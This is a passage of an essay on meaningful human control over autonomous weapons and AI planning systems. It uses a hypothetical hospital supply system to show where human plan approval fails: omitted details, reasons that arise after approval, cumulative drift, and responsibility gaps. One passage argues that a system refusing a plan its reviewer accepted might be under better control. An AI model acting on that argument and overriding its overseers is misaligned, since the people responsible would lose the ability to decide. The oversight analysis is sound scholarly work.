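Someone could object that rules for autonomous weapons are wrong for the hospital group's system. A person there says yes before anything happens, so perhaps the system only gives advice.

The ICRC does treat advice differently. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, strikes when its sensors detect something, such as heat, shape or movement, that fits a general target profile. The weapon need not use AI, so a landmine qualifies. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support systems, the computer tools that help people decide. These raise problems of their own, which the ICRC discusses in a separate submission on military AI.

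The ICRC does not apply its definition to civilian software, so what follows is an analogy. An orchestrated system with plan approval only gives advice until the reviewer accepts the plan. It then acts on its own, and its services respond to stock levels, suppliers' replies and new forecasts much as a weapon responds to its sensors. Whether the system is more like an advisory tool or an autonomous weapon depends on how much the accepted plan leaves open.

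| Wording of step three | What the system still decides | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| "Send 40 packs from hospital B and 15 from D at 3:50. Cancel the late order and buy 200 packs from the second supplier." | Almost nothing | Advice that a person has accepted |
| "Take up to 60 packs in total from hospitals B, D and F before 4:00." | Which of the three hospitals, and how much from each | An autonomous weapon under strict limits |
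| "Cover the antibiotic shortfall from stock elsewhere in the group." | Donors, quantities, times and suppliers | An autonomous weapon with a general target profile |

A reviewer who approves a plan that lists each action still makes the choices, even though a machine suggested them. But if the plan states only a goal, the system makes most of the choices, and approving it resembles switching on an autonomous weapon.

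States had to draw a similar line in September 2026, when their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, was settling what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the text distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a general class of targets. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If people specify only a class and the system picks targets within it, the system still counts as autonomous. The group's December 2025 draft had already said that setting the parameters of a target does not take a weapon outside the definition.

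The chair's explanation is hard to apply to the middle row of the table. Hospitals B, D and F are a specific group, but the planner may have put the group together and the reviewer may only have accepted it. In that case she decided on the list, but it would be a stretch to say she determined it. Her acceptance comes close to a choice of her own if she knows the three hospitals and could easily have named others, but not if she has no idea why those three are on the list.

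Naming every action also has drawbacks. The reviewer would have to check 60 actions in six minutes, which is why the system gave her a summary. A fully specified plan can also go out of date. Under the first wording, the service will take 40 packs from hospital B at 3:50 even if B needs them by then, while a service with more discretion might notice and look elsewhere. Even though the reviewer chose that transfer herself, she still needs a way to stop it.

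The middle wording is often the best compromise because it gives the system some room to respond to events while leaving few enough possibilities for a person to think through beforehand. It works only if the system cannot exceed the stated limits, and approving a plan, even a well-written one, does not ensure that.

### What states have accepted

States have not adopted the ICRC's rules or opened negotiations on a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, and at its Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate one, JURIST reported. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will not decide whether it will be binding until it has been drafted.

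The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome.

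States have made more progress on describing human control, although the description has become weaker. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with the law, and that states "should ensure" it. Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair had also moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part with rules specific to these weapons. This placement suits governments that deny that existing law requires human control.

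"Context-appropriate" is a reasonable qualifier, since a gun that defends a ship on the open sea may need less supervision than a drone over a town. But it also lets a government describe very thin control as suited to its context. The December draft's list of measures gives it some substance. A person must assess the legal obligations, under a responsible chain of command. The other measures restrict the weapon itself: limits on its operation, no significant changes to its own mission, timely deactivation by a person or a built-in mechanism, and a defined perimeter with only military objects as targets. Only the human assessment resembles plan approval. So even in a text that the ICRC considers incomplete, a person's judgement beforehand is one safeguard among several.

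In its August working paper, the ICRC called the July 2026 draft of the group's report "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and urged states to keep the measures on human control. It objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. A commentary from the Lieber Institute found that the report does little more than restate existing law. If so, it leaves little room for the ICRC's additions, which are meant to go beyond existing law.

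Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it read the text as not requiring constant or direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On its reading, a weapon may also carry out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. A defender of plan approval could similarly argue that a reviewer who authorised a plan also authorised whatever the system does under it. The argument has some force if the plan specifies which hospitals may give up stock, how much, and until when. If the plan's only instruction is to cover the shortfall, almost any transfer is within the parameters, including one that leaves another hospital without antibiotics.

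## Does a system with approved plans respond to human moral reasons?

A transfer that leaves another hospital without antibiotics can stay within an approved plan even if nobody in the hospital group wanted it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argue that people control a system only if it would behave differently when there was good moral reason to, which permission at the start does not guarantee.

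Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about weapons, but they intended their theory of meaningful human control to cover self-driving cars and other civilian machines too. They set a high standard, under which a person who is present and can influence part of a process still lacks control if they have no influence over another part that matters more morally.

### Guidance control

The theory grew out of an older question about when people are responsible for what they do. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza answer that a person needs "guidance control" over the action. This means that the mental process that produced it must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of going outdoors may know that she ought to help a person lying injured in the street, but the process behind her behaviour does not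 respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not really his.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process beyond the mind, so that it can include machines, the people who operate them and the screens those people use. They turn the demand that the process respond to reasons into the tracking condition, and the demand that it be the person's own into the tracing condition, which concerns whether somebody understands the system and answers for what it does.

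Fischer and Ravizza had to decide how responsive to reasons a person must be to count as responsible. Requiring a response to every good reason would excuse anyone who knowingly does wrong, since that person has failed to act on a good reason. A response to only one reason would be too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of recent theories of free will, gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz but would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, she is hardly responding to reasons in a sane way. Fischer and Ravizza's "moderate" standard therefore requires a sensible pattern of responses. It is stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them, so Matilda can be responsible for continuing to dance after she hears that her mother is hurt, as long as she recognises that she ought to stop and would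 respond to enough other reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza also apply the standard to the process that actually produced the action. The main Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the subject illustrates this with another invented case. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo and would happily switch to guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked. Unknown to him, a demon will make him keep playing the banjo if he shows any sign of stopping. The demon never has to act. Zappa could not have stopped, but he is playing for his own reasons, as we can see by leaving out the demon and asking how he would have responded to Hendrix.

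Likewise, the hospital system's planner, services and reviewer must together respond to reasons when working as they normally do. A pharmacist happened to notice the frozen stock figures at 2:20, but that counts in the system's favour only if checking them is part of somebody's job.

### Tracking the facts and the reasons

Most of the reasons a system should respond to will never come up while anyone is watching. To define responsiveness despite this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of when a true belief counts as knowledge.

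They explain his problem with a tennis match. Someone watching a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee as Roger Federer is about to beat Rafael Nadal. He comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that Federer has won and turns off the television. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. When play resumes, Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and he has decent grounds for it, but he does not know who won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

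Nozick therefore required more than a true belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations* sets out his two extra conditions as counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would happen if things were different. Applied to a method for finding out whether some statement P is true, they become:

- If P were false, the method would not report P.
- If P were true, the method would report P.

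Let P be "this ward has less than two days' supply of the antibiotic". If a monitor froze at midnight, its figure may still be correct at two in the morning, provided the ward has used none since. But the figure would be correct by luck, as the tennis fan was, because the monitor would have shown the same figure if the ward had run out at one.

For a weapon, P might be "there are children at the target". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to detect children when they are there and not when they aren't. The system must also track the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and act on them. A weapon that correctly detected children and attacked anyway would track the facts but not the reasons. They accept a system that works with probabilities if it is reliable enough for its purpose, though people have to decide how reliable is enough.

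A system can also get good results by tracking the wrong thing. Their best-known example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. They describe it as unfailing on new photographs, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who reported the original experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it then classified any animal as a wolf if the picture had snow or a light patch at the bottom.

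They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations of what the classifier had relied on in each picture, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The sample was small and the classifier artificial, but plan approval has the same weakness. Suppose the transfer service chooses donor hospitals by how little they have ordered lately. This works on most nights, because a hospital that orders little usually has plenty. But a hospital whose ordering software has broken down also orders little, and it may be nearly out of stock. The reviewer cannot tell from even a careful reading whether the service considered how much stock each hospital has or only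 how little it ordered, because the plan would say "Cover the antibiotic shortfall from stock elsewhere in the group" in both cases.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to human reasons but don't specify whose. A system can be under meaningful human control without responding to its operator at every moment, if it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. How responsive it must be depends on the setting. A service robot in healthcare should respond more to a user's distress than one in a shop should.

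They also accept that a system can be under control and still do wrong. If a commander deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the law, they say, the weapon tracks her reasons and she is clearly to blame. This is in slight tension with a condition about *moral* reasons.

### Which reasons, and whose?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later sorted reasons by their distance from an action, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on their work. Proximal reasons are close to a single action in time and narrow in content, such as a reason to brake now or to send this draft. Distal reasons are further off in time, broader, and apply to many actions, such as a plan to get home safely or a duty to keep unpublished work confidential. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way whenever there is reason to,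 and still fail to follow the driver's plan of getting home safely rather than quickly. In the hospital group, tonight's shortage on one ward is a proximal reason to move 40 packs, while the principle that patients should get fair treatment wherever they live is a distal reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a simple rule for designers, under which a system acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. They admit that other rules are possible, and theirs favours safety over the user's freedom. Under their rule, a system that declined to carry out a plan its reviewer had accepted, because the plan would leave a hospital dangerously short, might be under better human control than one that carried it out.

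Veluwenkamp asked whether a system should track the reasons that people act on or the reasons they have. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody has noticed it. Suppose the reviewer accepts a transfer because she believes that the donor hospital has a week's supply, when it has only three days'. The facts may well count against the transfer, and if they do, a system that sends the packs does what she intended but acts against the normative reasons.

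Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, drawing on the theories of responsibility behind guidance control. A person with an irresistible addiction also acts on motivating reasons, since he wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy him, but he cannot respond to the good reason to stop. Responding to motivating reasons therefore cannot be what makes people responsible.

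This seems right, and it makes the tracking condition harder for plan approval to meet. The reviewer's acceptance shows what persuades her, but it is evidence of what the facts support only to the extent that she knows them.

Veluwenkamp's argument improves the theory but also makes it harder to use the tracking condition to identify who is responsible. Supporters of the condition hoped it would pick out the person whose reasons the system tracks, but some normative reasons belong to everybody. If a transfer would relieve suffering, and relieving suffering is a reason for anyone to act, then the software designer has that reason as much as the reviewer does. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are like this. If they are right, tracking moral reasons cannot identify any particular person as responsible.

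Baum and colleagues reply that these reasons come with a person's role. The head of a research group has a duty to make time for students because she is their supervisor, and a duty of confidentiality because she belongs to her institution. A system that tracks such reasons is tracking her reasons, even if the duties rest on something that applies to everyone. They acknowledge that this restricts the theory to cases where someone occupies a suitable role.

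In a hospital group, the reviewer's job is to keep all the hospitals supplied, while a pharmacist at one of them looks after that hospital's patients, so the same 40 packs give them different reasons to act. Their roles explain whose reasons these are, but not which should prevail. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing rather than tracking to decide who is responsible. This narrower use of tracking is enough for judging plan approval, where the important question is whether the facts that count for or against an action affect what the system does.

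### Changing one thing at a time

We can test whether a system responds to human moral reasons by imagining that one of those reasons changes, while the reviewer remains attentive and competent, and working out whether the system would act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, so if the change leads the reviewer to reject a plan, the system has responded.

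| What is different | Would the system act differently? |
|---|---|
| The reviewer objects to a step in the summary | Yes |
| She would object to a detail that the summary omits | Not because of the approval |
| The reason arises after she has accepted the plan | Not until the next review |
| The monitor's data are wrong | Only if the error shows in the plan |
| The objection is to a pattern over many plans | No, if she sees one plan at a time |

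Approval works best for the steps that the reviewer can see. Suppose step five of a plan would switch one hospital to a cheaper brand of anaesthetic, and the reviewer knows that the staff there had trouble with that brand last year. She strikes out the step, so the system does not carry it out. Without that reason, she would have approved it. A fully automatic system would have switched brands either way, unless someone had told it about the trouble.

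But the system has responded to her objection, not necessarily to her reason for it. If she does not explain why she struck out the step, or the planner does not store her explanation, the planner may propose it again two hours later, possibly to a colleague who does not know about the anaesthetic. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, describes a similar problem with AI tools for making pictures, music and text. A user can reject one result after another while the tool keeps returning to its usual style. Cao thinks a rejection should remove the result and also change the direction of later work.

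Approval also handles reasons against an action better than reasons for one. The reviewer may know that a heatwave is coming and that the hospitals will need more intravenous fluids, but the plan doesn't include ordering them. She can add a ninth step if she is able to edit the plan, but if she can only accept or reject it, neither choice will get the fluids ordered. Cao makes the same point about someone who chooses repeatedly among a tool's suggestions. The tool may respond to every click, but if the person can never introduce her own option, her reasons may have little influence on the result.

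The next change concerns a detail the summary omits. Suppose a hospital has reserved 25 of its 40 packs for patients having surgery in the morning. The reviewer would refuse the transfer if she knew. But step three has the same wording whether or not the packs are reserved, so in both cases she accepts it and the service takes the packs.

The approver's decision can depend only on the summary and on what she already knows. If two different lists of actions produce the same summary, and she knows nothing that would distinguish them, she has to treat them alike. When an eight-line summary covers 60 actions, many different lists will share it.

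The system may still leave the 25 packs alone if the transfer service checks for reserved stock. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this as tracking, since a designer anticipated the reason and built in a response. But the approval contributes nothing to that tracking. It would help only if the summary included the details that a reasonable person might object to.

A reason can also arise after the reviewer has accepted the plan. As with the frozen stock figures, the approval rule then gives her no way to act on it before the next review. Cases like this would be common. If reasons arise at random times during the cycle and the actions are evenly spread, about half the reasons will arise before the action they concern, when it could still be prevented.

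A defender of approval could say that the system does respond to such reasons, only later, because the next plan can undo some of what the last one did. Delay does not always rule out tracking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds to its driver on Earth about 14 minutes late, and they still count it as responding to his reasons. This defence works for surplus bandages, which a van can collect in the morning, but not for a drug that the manufacturer recalled just after the review and that a patient has already taken.

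Some reasons exist only because the system has already acted. Cao observes that artists often discover what they want by seeing what a tool produces, so the tool may have no complete set of reasons to follow at the start. A hospital reviewer has a clearer idea of what she wants, but she too learns from results. She may not think to object to sending vans over a mountain road at night until a driver gets stuck there. Frequent approval helps because she can apply the lesson to the next plan two hours later, which she couldn't do if she had approved a single plan for the whole week.

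Wrong data are harder to handle because the reviewer and the planner usually rely on the same figures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that faulty sensor data caused many aircraft crashes, and that people who reason from false information are likely to reach bad conclusions. Nozick's two conditions help show which errors a reviewer might catch.

If the monitor reports a shortage that does not exist, the planner proposes a remedy that the reviewer can question. She may remember that the hospital received a large delivery the day before. But if the monitor misses a real shortage, the planner proposes nothing for her to review. Approval therefore gives some protection against false alarms but almost none against missed shortages, which are probably more dangerous in a hospital. Having someone count the boxes on the shelf would help catch missed shortages, while a second reviewer reading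 the same screen would add little.

### Sixty reasonable plans

The last change is an objection to a pattern across plans. Suppose the hospital group also runs a small rural clinic, and each plan moves 1% of the clinic's remaining stock to a hospital that needs it more that night. Normal deliveries replace what the clinic uses, so only the transfers change its stock. If the clinic starts with 1,000 packs of medicine, the first plan moves ten, and after *n* plans 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ packs remain.

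| Day | Plans approved so far | Packs left at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 886 |
| 2 | 24 | 786 |
| 3 | 36 | 696 |
| 4 | 48 | 617 |
| 5 | 60 | 547 |

After five days, the clinic has about 55% of its original stock. No plan took more than ten packs, and the last took fewer than six. If the reviewers work eight-hour shifts, each sees four plans per shift, and the stock falls by about 4% in that time.

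Each of the 60 decisions may have been right about its own transfer. A hospital needed the packs that night, and the clinic could manage without them. The system responded well to these proximal reasons, but it did not respond to the distal reason that rural patients should also be able to get their medicines. If the hospital group had cared nothing about rural patients, the reviewers would have seen the same 60 plans and could have accepted them on the same grounds.

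On Veluwenkamp's view, the reason counts whether or not anybody was thinking about rural patients that week. The clinic may also have been badly overstocked, in which case 547 packs are plenty. The outcome would then be fine, but only by luck, since the system would have taken the same share from a clinic that needed everything it had.

Baum and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an imaginary AI secretary that works for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, either because the time is taken or because the topic is minor. But most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time. The researcher cares about supervising her students and would object if she saw the pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Baum and colleagues conclude that somebody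 has to set out the distal reasons before the system starts acting.

To limit the total loss by being stricter about each plan, the reviewers would have to refuse transfers that are harmless in themselves, at a time when a hospital needs the packs. They would also have to know how many more plans were coming. Suppose the group is willing for the clinic to lose at most 20% of its stock over 60 plans. If every plan takes the same share of the remaining stock, that share can be no more than 1 − 0.8^(1/60), or about 0.37%, which is fewer than four packs in the first plan.

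Showing reviewers the running total would be better. If the screen showed that the clinic had 1,000 packs at the start of the week and now had 802, an attentive reviewer would notice the drop. If her limit were 20%, she would refuse the 23rd plan, less than two days after the first transfer, because it would bring the stock down to 794.

For this clinic the reply succeeds, and a running total is easy to add. But the total, not the approval requirement, lets the reviewer respond to the distal reason, and a system could require approval of every plan without displaying a total. How the screen presents the total also matters. If it compared the clinic's stock with the level 24 hours earlier, reviewers from the second day on would always see a fall of about 11%, and might reasonably take that for normal daily variation.

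A group with 12 sites and 300 medicines would also have 3,600 totals, one for each medicine at each site. That is far too many to check in six minutes, so software would have to choose which ones to display. Whoever wrote the rule for choosing them would decide which distal reasons the reviewer gets a chance to consider.

The theory does not require the reviewer to catch the problem herself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it drove in a separate lane with no cyclists. The hospital group could likewise prevent the transfer service from taking the clinic's stock. The service could then no longer gradually deplete the clinic's supplies, but city hospitals could draw on them in an emergency only if a person arranged it.

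Neither a running total nor a protected stock helps with a pattern that nobody has thought of. The researcher could count the meetings her AI secretary had declined and learn nothing about her students, unless she also checked who had requested them. In the hospital group, plan after plan might put off orders for the least common medicines because the delays affected so few people. Patients with rare diseases would keep waiting even though each site's total stock looked healthy.

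## Can the outcome be traced to someone who understood and answers for it?

If patients with rare diseases wait too long for their medicines, somebody will ask who was responsible. It is easy to name the reviewer, because the approval record shows who accepted each plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would first ask whether she understood the system she is answering for, because their tracing condition requires that understanding.

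Philosophers use the word "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver who causes an accident. At the moment of the crash, she may be too incapacitated to be responsible for her driving. But she chose to drink, knowing she would drive and might cause an accident, so her responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea or tampered with her brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

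Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with several people and machines. One of their examples is a pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot normally leaves split-second manoeuvres to the system, but sometimes he ought to override it. Before he flies, he should check, or have someone check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure. But no pilot can inspect everything, so if an engineer or mechanic made a mistake the pilot could not have discovered, responsibility traces back to them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably hard.

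The hospital reviewer has a similar duty to find out whether her screen shows what she needs to refuse a bad plan. If she has known for months that the summaries omit donor hospitals and has said nothing, she bears some responsibility for a harmful transfer, even though she could not have spotted it at two in the morning. If she complained and her managers did not change the screen, they bear most of the responsibility.

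The condition also draws on guidance control's requirement that a decision process be the person's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves believing, on suitable evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter knows the result is random, so she cannot blame the coin. A reviewer who accepts plans based on forecasts she knows to be unreliable is in much the same position, but a reviewer with good reason to trust the forecasts is not.

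### One person has to meet both requirements

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to satisfy both of these:

- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects.

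The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a weapon whose programmers know its limits well. The programmers don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do. If the weapon kills civilians, even though nobody intended any misuse, there is a responsibility gap, which means that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

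The same thing could happen in the hospital group. Suppose an outside supplier provides the demand forecaster and remotely installs a new version that predicts demand better overall but worse for rarely used medicines. The supplier's engineer knows this and mentions it in technical notes sent to the hospital group's IT department. He assumes that the reviewer, who approves every plan, will correct any forecast that looks too low. The reviewer accepts responsibility for keeping the hospitals supplied, but nobody has told her about the update.

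One hospital uses 12 vials a month of a medicine for a rare bleeding disorder. The new version forecasts six, so the planner orders six, and the vials run out halfway through the month. By then the reviewers have accepted about 180 plans. None of the summaries mentioned the medicine, because an order for a few vials is too small to appear among the eight steps.

| Person | Knows about the weakness? | Accepts responsibility for shortages? |
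|---|---|---|
| Supplier's engineer | Yes | No |
| IT manager who received the notes | Only if he read them | No |
| Reviewer | No | Yes |

The engineer's case reveals a problem with the condition's wording. He doesn't feel responsible, but he is surely "in a position to understand" that patients might blame him. If the condition is read literally, he meets both requirements and there is no gap. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon's programmers as failing the condition because they don't feel responsible, so it is evidently meant to require more than the ability to understand that others might blame them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives a later version that fits the example better. It requires people to have enough moral awareness of their role and the capacity to live up to it. The engineer lacks the awareness,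 and probably the capacity, since he never sees the plans.

The engineer seems to be to blame if he knew that reviewers see only eight lines, because he knew about the weakness and left a stranger to make up for it. If the hospital group had told him that they check every forecast, his assumption was reasonable. In either case, blaming him afterwards does not get the patient the medicine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires more than someone to blame; it requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent harm. Here the engineer had the knowledge, while the reviewer had the motivation.

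Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the theory is deliberately vague about how much a person has to understand, so that it can suit different settings. It might require knowing how the system usually behaves, or expert knowledge of its inner logic. An example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggests that knowing a system's limits can be enough. A properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, even if he could not explain why it did so. By the same reasoning, the reviewer does not need to know the mathematics behind the forecasts, only that they are unreliable for rarely used medicines, which the supplier could have told her in one sentence.

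An orchestrated system makes even this modest understanding harder. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the condition to each relevant action, so different people can satisfy it for different actions. But the shortage of vials resulted from the forecaster, the planner and the design of the summary together, so somebody needs to understand how these parts combine. The engineer may not know that small orders never reach the reviewer's screen, and whoever designed the screen may not know that some forecasts are too low.

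That becomes even harder when the parts belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every AI agent from those in which several organisations' agents interact. In the second kind, no organisation can control the whole system alone, and failures can arise that "no single organisation's controls can reach". If a medicine wholesaler used its own AI agent to answer the hospital group's orders, the group might have no right to inspect that agent.

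### What a signature cannot supply

Plan approval records who accepted which plan and when, but tracing the outcome to someone depends on what that person understood before the plan ran. The reviewer's signature at 2:05 is not evidence that she understood the forecaster.

Kozlovski makes a similar point about the safety driver, the employee who sits in a self-driving test car to take over in an emergency. A company cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming this driver as the responsible person. The driver must have the right training, and the car must make it feasible for the driver to act on the responsibility. A hospital group that made the reviewer answer for all 60 actions in a plan would come close to naming her arbitrarily, because she can't see most of them or stop them.

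Stating the reviewer's duties more strictly doesn't help either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. Saxon's list includes the weapon's range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it is used, whether the mission needs closer supervision, whether staff can switch the weapon off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that official procedures can require commanders to assess all this without making them able to do it. Similarly, a job description that requires the reviewer to "ensure safe supply" doesn't make her able to do so.

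More detailed records would help mainly after the event. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a few experts may eventually be able to explain a complex system's behaviour, even though nobody involved could have predicted it. If the hospital group kept every forecast and order, an analyst might need a week to work out why the vials ran out, and the reviewer would still have had no warning on the night.

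A person can have full authority over a decision without being to blame for everything wrong with it. Kozlovski discusses a hypothetical executive, Herbert, who has the final say over hiring and rejects an applicant because his software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, Herbert has good reason to trust it, and he cannot see how it reaches its recommendations. The philosophers who devised the case argue that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, because he was not in a position to know that he was discriminating. He may still owe the applicant an explanation, which is a different kind of responsibility. The reviewer had just as little reason to suspect the forecast of six vials.

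### Blaming the nearest person

An inquiry that relies on signatures can blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from people who may have had as much control or more.

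Elish begins with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room did not show the cooling water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chose to keep the reactor running.

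Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. The plane's design made recovery harder because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning also stopped once the nose was extremely high, and came back whenever a pilot began to lower it. Airbus had recognised the sensor fault and begun replacing the parts, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

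According to Elish, aviation rules encourage this pattern. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software controls most of a typical flight. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when the autopilot and the pilot fail together, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. Plan approval could easily work the same way. If the hospital group considers its system working correctly whenever a reviewer has had her six minutes, it will count every harmful plan as the reviewer's mistake.

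Elish illustrates her concept with a few accidents, drawing mostly on American press coverage, so her paper does not show how common moral crumple zones are. The operators and pilots in those accidents also made serious mistakes. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries, and because the technicians had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned except from patients' reports of pain.

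If she is right, the reviewer is most at risk after a sudden and visible failure, such as a ward running out of antibiotics overnight because of a transfer the reviewer approved. Nothing malfunctioned, and the reviewer's name is on the plan. The shortage of vials, by contrast, develops over two weeks, which gives investigators more reason to look into the supplier's update.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while that software was driving. But Elish reports that within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors charged the driver in 2020. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it too simple to treat the driver as the only person in control. They would assign some of the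 moral blame to Uber, for choosing to test features on public roads before they were safe, and some to Arizona's authorities, for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies.

### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in four kinds of responsibility: culpability (blame), moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Having a person approve an AI system's plan narrows each gap somewhat but closes none of them.

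| Gap | What is missing | What approval contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | The reviewer can be to blame for errors she could see |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons to one another | She can explain why she accepted a step |
| Public accountability | Public bodies able to explain their actions to citizens | A record of who accepted which plan |
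| Active responsibility | People aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | One person with a clear duty to check |

Approval best settles who is culpable when the mistake is visible in the plan. If step five cancels a hospital's entire insulin order and the reviewer accepts it without good reason, it is fair to blame her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to avoid both scapegoating and impunity, but approval can produce both at once when the mistake lies outside the summary. The reviewer is blamed for the missing vials, and nobody examines how the supplier announces its updates.

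Moral accountability covers ordinary questions about why people did what they did, whether or not they are accusations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses AI to make a diagnosis and cannot explain it to her patient. The reviewer can tell a colleague that she accepted step three because a hospital was short of antibiotics. Because she approved the plan, the colleague also knows to ask her why his own hospital had to give up 40 packs, but she may have no answer.

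If the hospital group is a public body, it also has to explain itself to citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how government computer systems have shifted discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. In the United States, some contractors could not or would not explain errors in the systems that states used to allocate welfare benefits. Similarly, if the hospital group's supplier kept the forecaster's workings secret, the group could publish every approval with the reviewer's name and still be unable to explain why the forecaster halved its estimate for a rare medicine.

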